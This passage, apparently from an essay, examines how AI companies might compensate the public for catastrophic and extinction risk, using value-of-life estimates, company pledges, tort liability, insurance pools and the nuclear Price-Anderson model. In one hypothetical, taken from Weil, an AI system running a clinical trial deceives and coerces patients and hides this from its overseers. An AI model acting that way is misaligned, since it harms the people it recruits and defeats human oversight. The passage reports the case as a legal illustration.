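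Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, examines the philosopher Jeff McMahan's argument using Jonathan Glover's example of a pill that makes everyone alive as happy as possible but also infertile. If everyone took it, humanity would die out without anyone now alive being worse off. McMahan thinks this would still be worse than humanity surviving, partly because of the good lives that other people could have had.

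McMahan supports this by noting that most people agree it is wrong to create a child who will only suffer, and that the child's suffering is the reason. By the same reasoning, a child's happiness should count in favor of creating it. Roberts accepts that possible people matter and that a happy life would benefit them, but rejects the conclusion. The miserable child exists in the outcome where it suffers, but the happy child never exists in the outcome where it misses out. Roberts therefore thinks a loss can count against an outcome only if the person who bears it exists at some time in that outcome.

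Contractualists have also resisted the idea of a debt to possible people. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017) argues that, on a contractualist view, extinction is wrong because of the pain, death and psychological trauma it causes existing people, not because it prevents births. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020) challenges the assumption that merely possible people have no claim to be brought into existence.

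Even if Beard and Kaczmarek are right, no pledge could pay such a claim, because people who are never born cannot receive money and anyone who is born has not suffered the loss. The dispute affects how strong the reasons to avoid extinction are, but not what a company owes to people already alive. Killing eight billion people would be a terrible wrong on both Roberts's view and McMahan's.

The end of humanity could also be bad without being a loss to possible people. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) considers the view that humanity is valuable for its own sake, which gives people reason to preserve it whether or not more happy lives would make the world better. If that view is right, extinction would destroy that value, but there would be no person whom a company could repay for its loss.

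Some of the loss does fall on living people. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people do now would seem less worthwhile if they knew that nobody would live after them. A scientist may work on a cure that will take 50 years, and parents save for grandchildren they have not met. A company that puts the future in doubt can make these activities less worthwhile today. Money might help the scientist find other work, but it could not restore her confidence that someone will finish the cure.

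### Preventing the loss

Keating thought that because damages cannot repair a death, the only real cure for such a harm is to avoid it, and that safety regulation may serve people better than an institution designed to repair losses. The argument is stronger for extinction, which would also kill everyone who might have received damages.

If a company shared $1 billion equally among everyone alive, each person would get about 12 cents. If it spent the same sum on safety and cut the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,300 lives on average. Nobody knows how much $1 billion would reduce the risk, but even a small reduction would be worth more than 12 cents to most people. The spending would also come before a catastrophe, when it could still help people who would otherwise die.

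Cash could then compensate people for the remaining danger, provided that they received it early enough to use. A company that could not make such a payment large enough, or could not give people a real chance to refuse, could still choose not to build the dangerous system. Some people might then die of diseases that AI could have cured, but the company would not owe compensation for a danger it had never created.

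## How large a payment would have to be

Governments put a price on small risks of death when they decide, for instance, whether a safer road junction is worth its cost. The same method gives a rough estimate of what an AI company would owe for exposing people to danger. The estimate is the number of people exposed, multiplied by the probability of death the company adds for each person, multiplied by the value of a statistical life. That value is the amount people accept or pay for small changes in their chance of death, scaled up to one expected death.

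If 10,000 roofers each earn an extra $600 a year for a one-in-10,000 chance of dying from the job that year, they receive $6 million between them, and on average one of them dies. Their value of a statistical life is therefore $6 million. Official American values are higher. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department follows a method from Trottenberg and Rivkin's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013) and raises the figure as prices and real incomes rise.

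### A worked illustration

The probabilities in this section are illustrations, not estimates of any company's risk. Suppose a company exposes 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, to an added 1% chance of death. At a round $13 million per statistical life, the payment would be 340 million × 0.01 × $13 million, or about $44 trillion. Using the current official value raises it to about $48 trillion, around a year and a half of American economic output.

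| Added chance of death | Owed to each person | Owed to 340 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,420 | $483 billion |
| 1% | $142,000 | $48.3 trillion |
| 10% | $1.42 million | $483 trillion |

If the company exposed all 8.3 billion people to the 1% risk, and everyone's life were valued at the American figure, it would owe about $1,180 trillion, or roughly ten years of world output. These totals cover only exposure to the risk. They exclude compensation for people who are later harmed, compensation for giving the public no say, and punitive damages.

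### What the present pledges would cover

The same calculation can also show how much added risk a fund of a given size could pay for. At $13 million per statistical life, a $50 billion fund would cover an added risk of death of about 0.001%, or one chance in 88,000, for each of 340 million people.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is larger than that. The company's shares traded at $114.44 on the morning of December 4, 2026, according to *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. At that price, the fund's 847 million shares were worth about $97 billion. Divided among Americans, that is about $285 each, which would cover a risk of 0.002%, or one in 50,000, at the official value of $14.2 million. Divided among everyone in the world, it would cover a risk of less than one in a million. The OpenAI Foundation's holdings, which EconoTimes put at $167 billion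 at the end of 2025, would cover a risk of about 0.0035% for Americans.

The amount also changes for reasons unrelated to danger. Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85 in late November and reached $124.17 on December 4, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The fund's value therefore rose from about $63 billion to $105 billion in less than two weeks. Both pledges would raise less than these figures suggest if the holders tried to sell so many shares quickly.

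### When the risk is not small

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, and it cannot simply be multiplied to price a large one. For large risks, the price depends on whether it measures what people would pay to avoid the danger (willingness to pay) or what they would have to receive to accept it (willingness to accept). A person's wealth limits the first amount but not the second.

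To see how far they can diverge, suppose a woman has $2 million to spend over the rest of her life and values very small risks at the official rate. She can use a payment only if she survives. Suppose also that if her resources doubled, each further dollar would be worth a quarter as much to her. If *p* is her added chance of death, then in millions of dollars:

- **The most she would pay to avoid the risk** is 14.2*p* / (1 + 7.1*p*).
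- **The least she would accept to bear it** is 14.2*p* / (1 − 8.1*p*).

| Added chance of death | Standard method | Most she would pay | Least she would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,420 | $1,419 | $1,421 |
| 1% | $142,000 | $133,000 | $155,000 |
| 10% | $1.42 million | $830,000 | $7.5 million |
| 15% | $2.13 million | $1.03 million | No amount is enough |

At a one in 10,000 risk of death, the difference is trivial, so a regulator can use a single value for both. At 10%, the woman would need more than five times the standard sum. Above about 12%, even unlimited wealth could not improve her life enough to make up for the chance of losing it. The exact limit depends on the assumptions, and someone whose enjoyment of extra money faded more slowly as she got richer would have a higher limit or none. Real people may ask for more, since in surveys and experiments they usually want considerably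 more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

If people have a right not to be endangered, the company has to buy their agreement, so willingness to accept is the correct measure. Using willingness to pay would treat the company as entitled to impose the danger unless the public paid it to stop.

The standard method also assumes that people's risks are separate. When one roofer dies in a fall, her family and the other roofers live on. An added 1% risk to 340 million Americans means 3.4 million expected deaths, and the method gives the same total whether 3.4 million people are certain to die or there is a 1% chance that everyone will. Broome's objection to pricing deaths while the victims are unknown applies most directly to the first case. But the second case involves a further harm, the possible loss of everyone at once, which wages for dangerous work do not reflect. A roofer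 who would take $600 for a risk to herself might want far more if the same fall would also kill her children.

### Whose lives and which probability

People in poor countries can pay less for safety, so economists often use a lower value of a statistical life there. If the value fell in proportion to income, it would be $355,000 in a country with a fortieth of the average American income, and the nurse in Kenya would be owed $3,550 for a 1% risk instead of $142,000. A lower value can make sense when a poor country's government is choosing between clinics and roads, because its citizens have to give up other things to pay for either. It makes much less sense as a measure of what a rich foreign company owes, because the company would owe people less for endangering them just because they are poor. American agencies do not use a lower value for poor Americans.

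Officials also disagree about whether the value of a life should depend on age. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission valued a child's life at twice an adult's until February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The economist W. Kip Viscusi had told the commission in 2023 that its proposed approach had "no sound rationale". Since about a fifth of Americans are under 18, doubling the value for children would add about $10 trillion to the $48 trillion total.

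Disagreement about the probability can change the answer much more. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), specialists' forecasts implied an annual risk of extinction 143 times as high as did those of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Those forecasts are several years old and did not concern AI alone. But if estimates of the risk from an AI company differed as much, the company would owe Americans $48 trillion by one estimate and about $340 billion by the other, and the public has no settled way to prove the higher figure.

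People who agree on the total risk could still disagree about how much of it a particular company adds. Suppose five companies together create a 10% risk, and that if one of them stopped, the risk would fall only to 9.5% because the others would take its place. Each could then say that it adds half a percentage point and owes Americans $24 trillion. Together they would pay for only 2.5 of the 10 percentage points. If they divided the whole risk equally, each would owe $97 trillion.

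No company could pay either sum. Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion at its IPO and would be worth about $2.1 trillion at the December 4 share price. Handing over the entire company would compensate Americans for an added risk of about 0.04% and leave nothing for anyone else. If people have a right not to be endangered by anyone who couldn't repay them, as in Thomson's more demanding version of the neighbor's right, then a company's inability to pay is a reason not to impose the risk, rather than a reason to pay what it can afford.

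### What society should spend on safety

A different question is how much to spend on making AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a March 2025 draft by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its economic output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person. Jones did not claim that the pandemic response was the right size, but thought it showed that large sums were at least worth considering.

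In the model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives at the end of a period of several years. She should keep spending on safety until the last dollar is worth as much to her as a dollar of consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk of extinction × value of life

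Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones used 180 years, which is $10 million divided by average consumption of $56,000 a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.018, so the person should spend about 1.8% of her income.

The main calculation makes more detailed assumptions:

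- Without any spending, there is a 1% chance of extinction in ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- One full year of economic output, spent on safety, would remove half of the part that can be removed.
- The welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

On these assumptions, Jones found that the best amount to spend was 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The amount fell to 8.3% if the starting risk was half as large, and rose to 29.5% if one future generation the size of today's population also counted. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, usually because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

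These figures seem too high for the value of life that Jones assumed. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years uses up 1.58 years of output, but lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only 0.6 years of consumption to someone whose life is worth 180 years of consumption. The figures are probably too high because the model calculates the fall in risk from all ten years of spending but subtracts only one year of lost consumption. If all ten years of lost consumption were included, no spending would be justified in the main case, and the starting risk would have to exceed about 2.4% before any spending was worthwhile.

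That correction weakens the argument more if the risk is 1% than if it is as high as many AI researchers estimate. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. If the starting risk is 5% and the other assumptions stay the same, the corrected model still supports spending about 8% of output a year. The result depends heavily on how much spending can reduce the risk, which nobody knows well.

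In Jones's model, people pay for safety that benefits themselves, regardless of who created the danger, so this spending is not compensation. If no amount of money could reduce the risk, the best safety budget would be zero, but the people exposed would still have a full claim to compensation from whoever put them in danger. If spending lowered the risk from 1% to 0.67%, each American would still be owed about $95,000 for the remaining risk, at the official value of a statistical life.

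A single charge could cover both a company's share of the safety budget and what it owes the people it exposes to risk. Jones noted that AI labs impose large costs on others and asked whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. Part of that revenue could instead go to the people exposed.

### Deducting the benefits

A company could object that these sums leave out the benefits it brings. If its AI also cures diseases, it might lower someone's overall chance of survival only slightly, or even raise it, and compensation is supposed to make up for a loss. American tort law allows a version of this argument. A court can reduce damages to account for a benefit from the same wrongful act, but generally only if the benefit is to the same interest that was harmed. A payment for a risk of death could therefore be reduced more easily for better medicine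 than for cheaper software.

In the simplest case, a modest health gain would offset the risk. With Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years, a 1% risk of immediate death reduces a person's life expectancy by 0.4 years. If successful AI would add *g* years, the gain offsets the risk when 0.99 × (40 + *g*) = 40, so *g* is about 0.4 years, or five months.

The result is the same in money. Spread evenly over 40 years, $14.2 million is $355,000 for each year of life. The person is owed $142,000 for the 1% risk, and the expected health gain is also worth $142,000, so no further payment is owed. To offset a 10% risk, the health gain would have to be about four and a half years. These gains are small compared with the 1,400-year lives that Bostrom considers possible. Jones also found in earlier work that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI reduced mortality.

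The calculation has to be done for each person. An 80-year-old with eight years left would break even on a 1% risk with an extra month of life, while a child with 75 years left would need about nine months. As with other benefits, the gain counts only toward what the company owes the person who receives it.

The size of the payment also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a slower project would have added 0.3 years of life with a 0.1% risk. The faster project leaves the average person no worse off than she would be in a world without AI. But the slower project would have raised her life expectancy by about a quarter of a year after accounting for the risk, which is worth roughly $92,000 at the same rate. If she was entitled to the slower project, the faster one leaves her worse off by that amount, despite its health gain.

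Offsetting also assumes that someone else may decide how the person put at risk should value the trade. Bostrom's heart patient can weigh her own tolerance for risk and how much she cares about the distant future, but an analyst calculating what a company owes makes these judgments for the person it puts at risk. The judgments can change the result. If that person values each year 3% less than the one before, the extra life needed to offset the risk rises from five months to about nine and a half, because she would receive it 40 years from now.

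She could also accept every figure and refuse anyway, so Häggström's complaint about consent still applies even if the health gains offset the entire payment owed for exposure to the risk.

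## Liability, insurance and funds that pay after a disaster

If an engineered virus made Ruth seriously ill, a share of AI profits would probably be worth least when she most needed it. Liability, insurance and compensation funds instead pay mostly after people get hurt.

| Promise | AI succeeds without a disaster | A disaster leaves survivors | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Pays if profits are extreme | Pays little or nothing unless extreme profits continue | Nothing |
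| Company shares | Pay, and are worth most | Lose value, perhaps all of it | Nothing |
| Tort liability | Nothing, except after smaller accidents | Pays victims who win in court, up to what the company has | Nothing |
| Insurance | Nothing, except after smaller accidents | Pays up to the policy's limit | Nothing |
| Compensation fund | Nothing, unless its rules also cover exposure | Pays victims until the money runs out | Nothing |
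| Cash now | Already paid | Already paid | Already paid, but useful only if people had time to spend it |

Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI succeeds and a 10% chance of a disaster that Ruth survives. One company promises her $1,000 if AI succeeds, and another promises $9,000 if there is a disaster. Each promise is worth $900 on average. The $1,000 might compensate her for having been in danger, but only the $9,000 would arrive when she had medical bills to pay.

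AI companies' share prices would probably fall sharply after a serious AI disaster, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). If Anthropic's shares fell by 90% from their price on the morning of December 4, its Public Benefit Fund would shrink from about $97 billion to less than $10 billion. If the company went bankrupt, the shares would probably be worthless, because creditors, including people who had won damages, are paid before shareholders. However, a disaster need not ruin every AI company. Customers might move to a rival of the company that caused it, and demand might rise for AI that could help design a vaccine.

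### Suing after an AI catastrophe

The United States has no special compensation scheme for AI catastrophes, so victims would mostly have to sue under ordinary tort law. In a negligence case, they would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that victims would need to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and that not building the AI does not count as one.

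Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove carelessness. As Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?*, people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger must pay for the resulting injuries, however careful they were. Courts could decide that developing advanced AI is abnormally dangerous in the same way, or legislatures could apply strict liability to it by statute.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI czar David Sacks have argued that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. But Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish how careful developers must be, or whether the developer or the user pays when an AI agent causes harm.

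The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive, partly because legal claims about AI are hard to prove, but it never adopted a proposed AI Liability Directive. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, adds that victims in other countries may not know which court can hear their case or which country's law applies. If a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model and it gives dangerous advice, the local company's liability may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is not.

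Victims who won in court might still not collect. Weil estimated in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that insurance policies had a limit of around $10 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of a $20 billion judgment. At the official US value of a statistical life, $20 billion would cover about 1,400 deaths. A million deaths would come to $14.2 trillion, nearly seven times Anthropic's total value at its December 4 share price.

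Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company also disclosed in the filing that its insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Some major insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies, though specialist firms are entering the market, as Trout (2026) describes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*.

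### Charging companies for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. The proposal includes strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages (money a court awards on top of compensation) after near misses.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it cannot recruit enough patients honestly, it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from the humans in charge. The drug injures 100 patients, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the patients as punitive damages. Each would receive $20 million,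 200 times the $100,000 they would also receive in compensation.

This calculation charges the company in full only if the near miss was certain to happen. If there was just a 10% chance that the system would reveal its faults in this way, the company would have expected to pay only $200 million. To make it expect to pay $2 billion, the award would have to be ten times as large:

| Chance of a near miss | Punitive damages needed | Multiple of the $10 million harm |
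|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | 200 |
| 10% | $20 billion | 2,000 |
| 1% | $200 billion | 20,000 |

The formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* allows for this by dividing by the harm the company should have expected, though the article suggests that courts could estimate this from the harm the system actually did. In simplified notation, a plaintiff's punitive award is *N* × (*c* / *C*) × (*e* / *E*), where:

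- *N* is the expected cost of harms too large to compensate.
- *c* is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C* is the total loss expected from accidents small enough to compensate.
- *e* measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and *E* is the average of that measure across all such injuries.

Suppose half of the $10 million came from the system's deception and half from an ordinary dosing error. Precautions that halved the harm from deception would also halve the catastrophic risk, so *e* is 1 for deception. Precautions that halved the harm from dosing errors would reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, so *e* is 0.2 for those errors. The average *e* is 0.6. The patients harmed by deception would then share about $1.67 billion, and those harmed by dosing errors about $333 million. A company would therefore save most by fixing the kind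 of fault that could lead to a catastrophe.

The 100 patients would receive $2 billion in punitive damages for a risk that the system imposed on everyone, and Ruth would receive nothing. The money would come to about $6 each if it were shared among all Americans. Weil's proposal could make a company pay for exposing people to risk, but it would repay those people only if a law required the money to go to them.

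### Causation, proof and bankruptcy

A company can contribute to a disaster without being legally responsible for it. In Weil's example, Meta releases a model that anyone can modify. If terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon, Meta could plausibly be liable. But Weil accepts that Meta could not plausibly be held liable if Chinese developers learned from the model, OpenAI rushed to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next system caused harm. Liability could therefore fail to cover much of the danger from companies racing one another.

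Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. If the two sides' experts disagreed by a factor of 143, as specialists and superforecasters did about the risk of extinction, one side might put the charge at $2 billion and the other at $14 million. Weil replies that juries only need to be roughly right on average, that the way a system fails gives them new evidence, and that regulators would need similar estimates. Trout (2024) doubts in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that unpredictable awards would make companies more careful, because a company might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

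Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt the plan, because courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the victim's loss. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare that tort law should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly, and play a secondary role after that.

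Punitive damages could also bankrupt a company. At the official value of a statistical life, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8.3 billion people has an expected cost of about $118 billion, far more than any insurance policy would cover. Compulsory insurance would at least make companies pay premiums before deploying a system, even if near misses were rare. But insurers would base those premiums on the claims they expected to pay, so the premiums would not reflect harm beyond the policy's limit. Weil also acknowledges that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely.

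### The nuclear comparison

The nuclear industry has long had an arrangement for accidents too large for one company to pay for. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage investment in nuclear power and to ensure that money would be available for victims. After an accident, it comes from these sources, according to Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025):

| Source | Who pays | Most it can provide |
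|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the plant | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Industry contributions | Owners of 95 reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners | About $750 million |
| **Total** | | **About $16.3 billion** |

The industry owes nothing beyond that total. Congress would have to decide whether to pay more, and the act does not specify where the money would come from. Owners pay the industry contributions only after an accident, and at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so the full amount could take more than six years to arrive.

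In return for the limit, reactor owners accept all liability for harm to the public and must give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. Insurers paid people quickly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes insurance adjusters advancing living expenses to evacuated families, and insurers later replacing lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. In total, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

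A larger accident would be much harder to cover. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has reportedly caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while liability for a similar accident in the United States would be limited to $47.8 billion. An AI-designed virus could do far more harm. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, about 1,000 times what Price-Anderson would provide for one reactor accident.

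Far fewer AI companies could share the cost than there are nuclear reactors, but those companies are very rich. Five developers could match the nuclear industry's $15 billion by contributing $3 billion each. To cover a $1 trillion disaster, each would have to contribute $200 billion, probably while its share price was falling.

### Proposals for AI

Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposed a version of the nuclear model with compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for routine losses and federal support for extreme ones. In July 2026, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues published a plan, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, with contributors from insurers, universities and AI companies. They expect private insurers to be able to cover catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and suggest combining several other sources of money for larger losses. They accept that no institution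 can insure against extinction, but think that insuring against smaller dangers linked to it could help control those dangers.

One suggestion is a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. AI developers would insure one another, so each would have a financial reason to check the others' safety. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes that a mutual should also enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance. A mutual with only a few members would have trouble if one disaster hurt them all.

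Catastrophe bonds would raise money from investors instead. Under the AI Frontiers proposal, investors would put cash into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets. Developers would pay the investors each year for taking the risk. If a defined AI disaster happened, the investors would lose some or all of their cash, which would go toward the damage. Unlike company shares, this money would keep its value in a disaster.

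But catastrophe bonds are expensive. AI Frontiers estimates that developers would pay 10% to 14% of the invested cash each year. Five companies paying $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. At the official value of a statistical life, $500 million would pay for about 35 deaths. According to the article, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

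Residual liability would make the rest of the industry pay when the company responsible could not. In Friedman's version, safer companies would owe less, which would give each company a reason to reduce its own risk and watch its rivals. Companies might still take more risks if others would share the cost. Friedman would address this mainly by making the responsible company exhaust its own money first. Sharing liability among several parties would also raise the largest harm they could pay for, though Weil estimated in a reply to a reader that the increase would be less than tenfold.

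Tran models a no-fault fund on vaccine injury programs, which pay injured people without making them prove that anyone was careless. After an AI-assisted outbreak, Ruth would have to show that the outbreak had made her ill, but not which safety test a company had skipped. An international fund could help people whose own countries have weak courts and insurance markets, if governments could agree on who should pay.

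Anthropic could turn part of its share pledge into a fund of this kind by selling shares now and putting the proceeds in government bonds. At the December 4 price, the fund could in theory hold $97 billion, about six times the Price-Anderson total for one reactor accident. A separate body would have to own the money, since the company's other creditors might otherwise claim it if Anthropic went bankrupt.

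### Public losses and private profits

Government support for such schemes can leave the public paying for the worst disasters while shareholders keep the profits from taking the risk. Weil objects to using Price-Anderson for AI for this reason. Weil also argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, so developers need a strong financial reason to find out. Tran also questions why public money should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good.

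Suppose an AI disaster costs $1 trillion and the industry's liability is capped at $16.3 billion. The companies would pay less than 2% of the cost, and victims or taxpayers would bear the rest. If the government compensated Ruth from taxes, she and the other victims would help pay for their own compensation. Only the money from the companies could count as repayment by them.

Supporters of liability limits reply that the public already bears these losses, because a bankrupt company cannot pay. Trout makes this argument in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which proposes strict but limited liability for AI developers. Governments would also find it hard to refuse help after a disaster, so they may do better to demand safety measures and fees beforehand. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues note that Price-Anderson has earned the American government a modest net income so far.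 That income does not show that the fees were high enough, since no accident has exhausted even a plant's own insurance.

Trout proposed in 2024 that the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on how dangerous the run is. Experts and the developers would estimate the risks through a survey designed to reward honest answers. The government would cover disasters that private insurers could not, and Trout recommended spending some of the fees on safety research. To break even on a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost it $1 trillion, the government would have to collect $10 billion and keep it for victims. If it spent half on research that did not reduce the risk, taxpayers would in effect be giving the developers a $5 billion subsidy.

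## Whether the promises can be enforced

If Anthropic never gave away a single share from its Public Benefit Fund, Ruth could complain but would have no obvious way to sue. She has no contract with the company, and it has not promised her any particular sum. To find out whether anyone could force a company to keep its pledge, a reader can ask five questions:

1. Is there a binding document, such as a contract, a trust deed or a statute?
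2. Does it give a definite amount and a date?
3. Can someone who wants the money paid go to court?
4. Are the assets out of the company's reach?
5. Does anything stop the company from changing the terms?

| Pledge | Binding document | Amount and date | Who could sue | Assets out of reach | Bar on amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause, if a company signed | Yes, a contract | A yearly formula | The distributor, or beneficiaries of a trust | No, until the company pays | Yes, unless the distributor agrees to a change |
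| OpenAI's old profit caps | Yes, but the terms were private | A formula, no date | The nonprofit or an attorney general | No | Too weak to save the caps |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | Yes | 26% at first, already transferred | The Foundation or an attorney general | Yes, though the boards overlap | Partial |
| OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment | None published | An amount, no date | An attorney general, but only over misuse or neglect | Yes | None known |
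| Anthropic's fund | No published duty to pay | 5% of shares, no date | Probably only shareholders, on narrow grounds | No | None known |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | No | 80% of equity, no date | Nobody | No | No |
| OpenAI's reported 5% offer | None yet | 5%, no date | Nobody yet | No | No |
| Sanders's tax, if Congress passed it | Yes, a statute | A one-time 50% | The government | Yes, after collection | No, Congress could repeal it |

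### When a promise to charity binds

American courts usually enforce a promise only if the person who made it got something in return or someone reasonably relied on it. In a 1927 New York case, a woman had promised Allegheny College $5,000, paid $1,000 and then changed her mind. The court made her estate pay the rest because the college, by accepting the first payment, had taken on a duty to name a scholarship fund after her. Under the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of the law, promises to charity are binding even if nobody relied on them, but few state courts have adopted that rule.

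An announcement that a company will devote shares to "the public good" is much harder to enforce than the promise to Allegheny College, because no particular charity has accepted it or done anything in return. The Anthropic founders' pledges are even harder to enforce, since a charity could hardly claim to have relied on a promise that the company calls revocable.

A completed gift is more secure than a promise. An Anthropic employee who has transferred shares to a donor-advised fund generally cannot take them back.

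### Who can sue for the public

A charity's beneficiaries usually cannot sue it, so a state attorney general does so for them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the OpenAI beneficiaries whom Delaware's attorney general represents as "all of humanity". Only voters in Delaware, a state of about a million people, elect that official, so a nurse in Kenya is represented but has no vote.

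Members of the public can still ask an attorney general to act. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). By then it had dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business, after pressure from Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings.

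The public has even less power over a public benefit corporation, the legal form of both Anthropic and OpenAI's business. Under Delaware law, its directors owe no duty to the people its public purpose is meant to help, and only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance that purpose against profit. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

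At Anthropic's price on the morning of December 4, $2 million would buy about 17,500 shares. Ruth and some friends could in theory raise the money and sue. They would probably lose, because Delaware courts uphold an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it unless no sensible person could have approved it. Most other shareholders would have little reason to join, since they gain if the company keeps the money. An attorney general could probably do little about Anthropic's fund until its assets reached a charity.

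### What the attorneys general secured from OpenAI

OpenAI's business still belongs partly to a charity, so the attorneys general had much more influence over its 2025 recapitalization, in which it removed the profit caps. They agreed not to object in return for a set of conditions. The main ones in California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) are:

- The OpenAI Foundation keeps its power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
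- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair and, within a year, one more Foundation director must stay off the company's board.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
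- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, weaker rights for itself or a move out of the state.

California can enforce these terms in the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. The attorneys general can also act against Foundation directors who neglect their duties to the charity, for example by letting the company release a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

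The conditions protect safety decisions much better than they protect money. California could sue if the directors misused the Foundation's assets, but it could not point to a missed payment on the $25 billion, because the conditions set no sum or deadline for charitable spending. The 21 days' notice gives the state time to object or go to court, but no automatic veto. Safety may be the right priority for Ruth, because stopping one dangerous model could be worth more to her than any grant. But stopping it would not repay her for past dangers.

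Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign whose leaders include a former OpenAI employee, called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan. It also listed serious gaps:

- Because the two boards overlapped almost completely, the directors would largely be supervising themselves.
- Other shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months.
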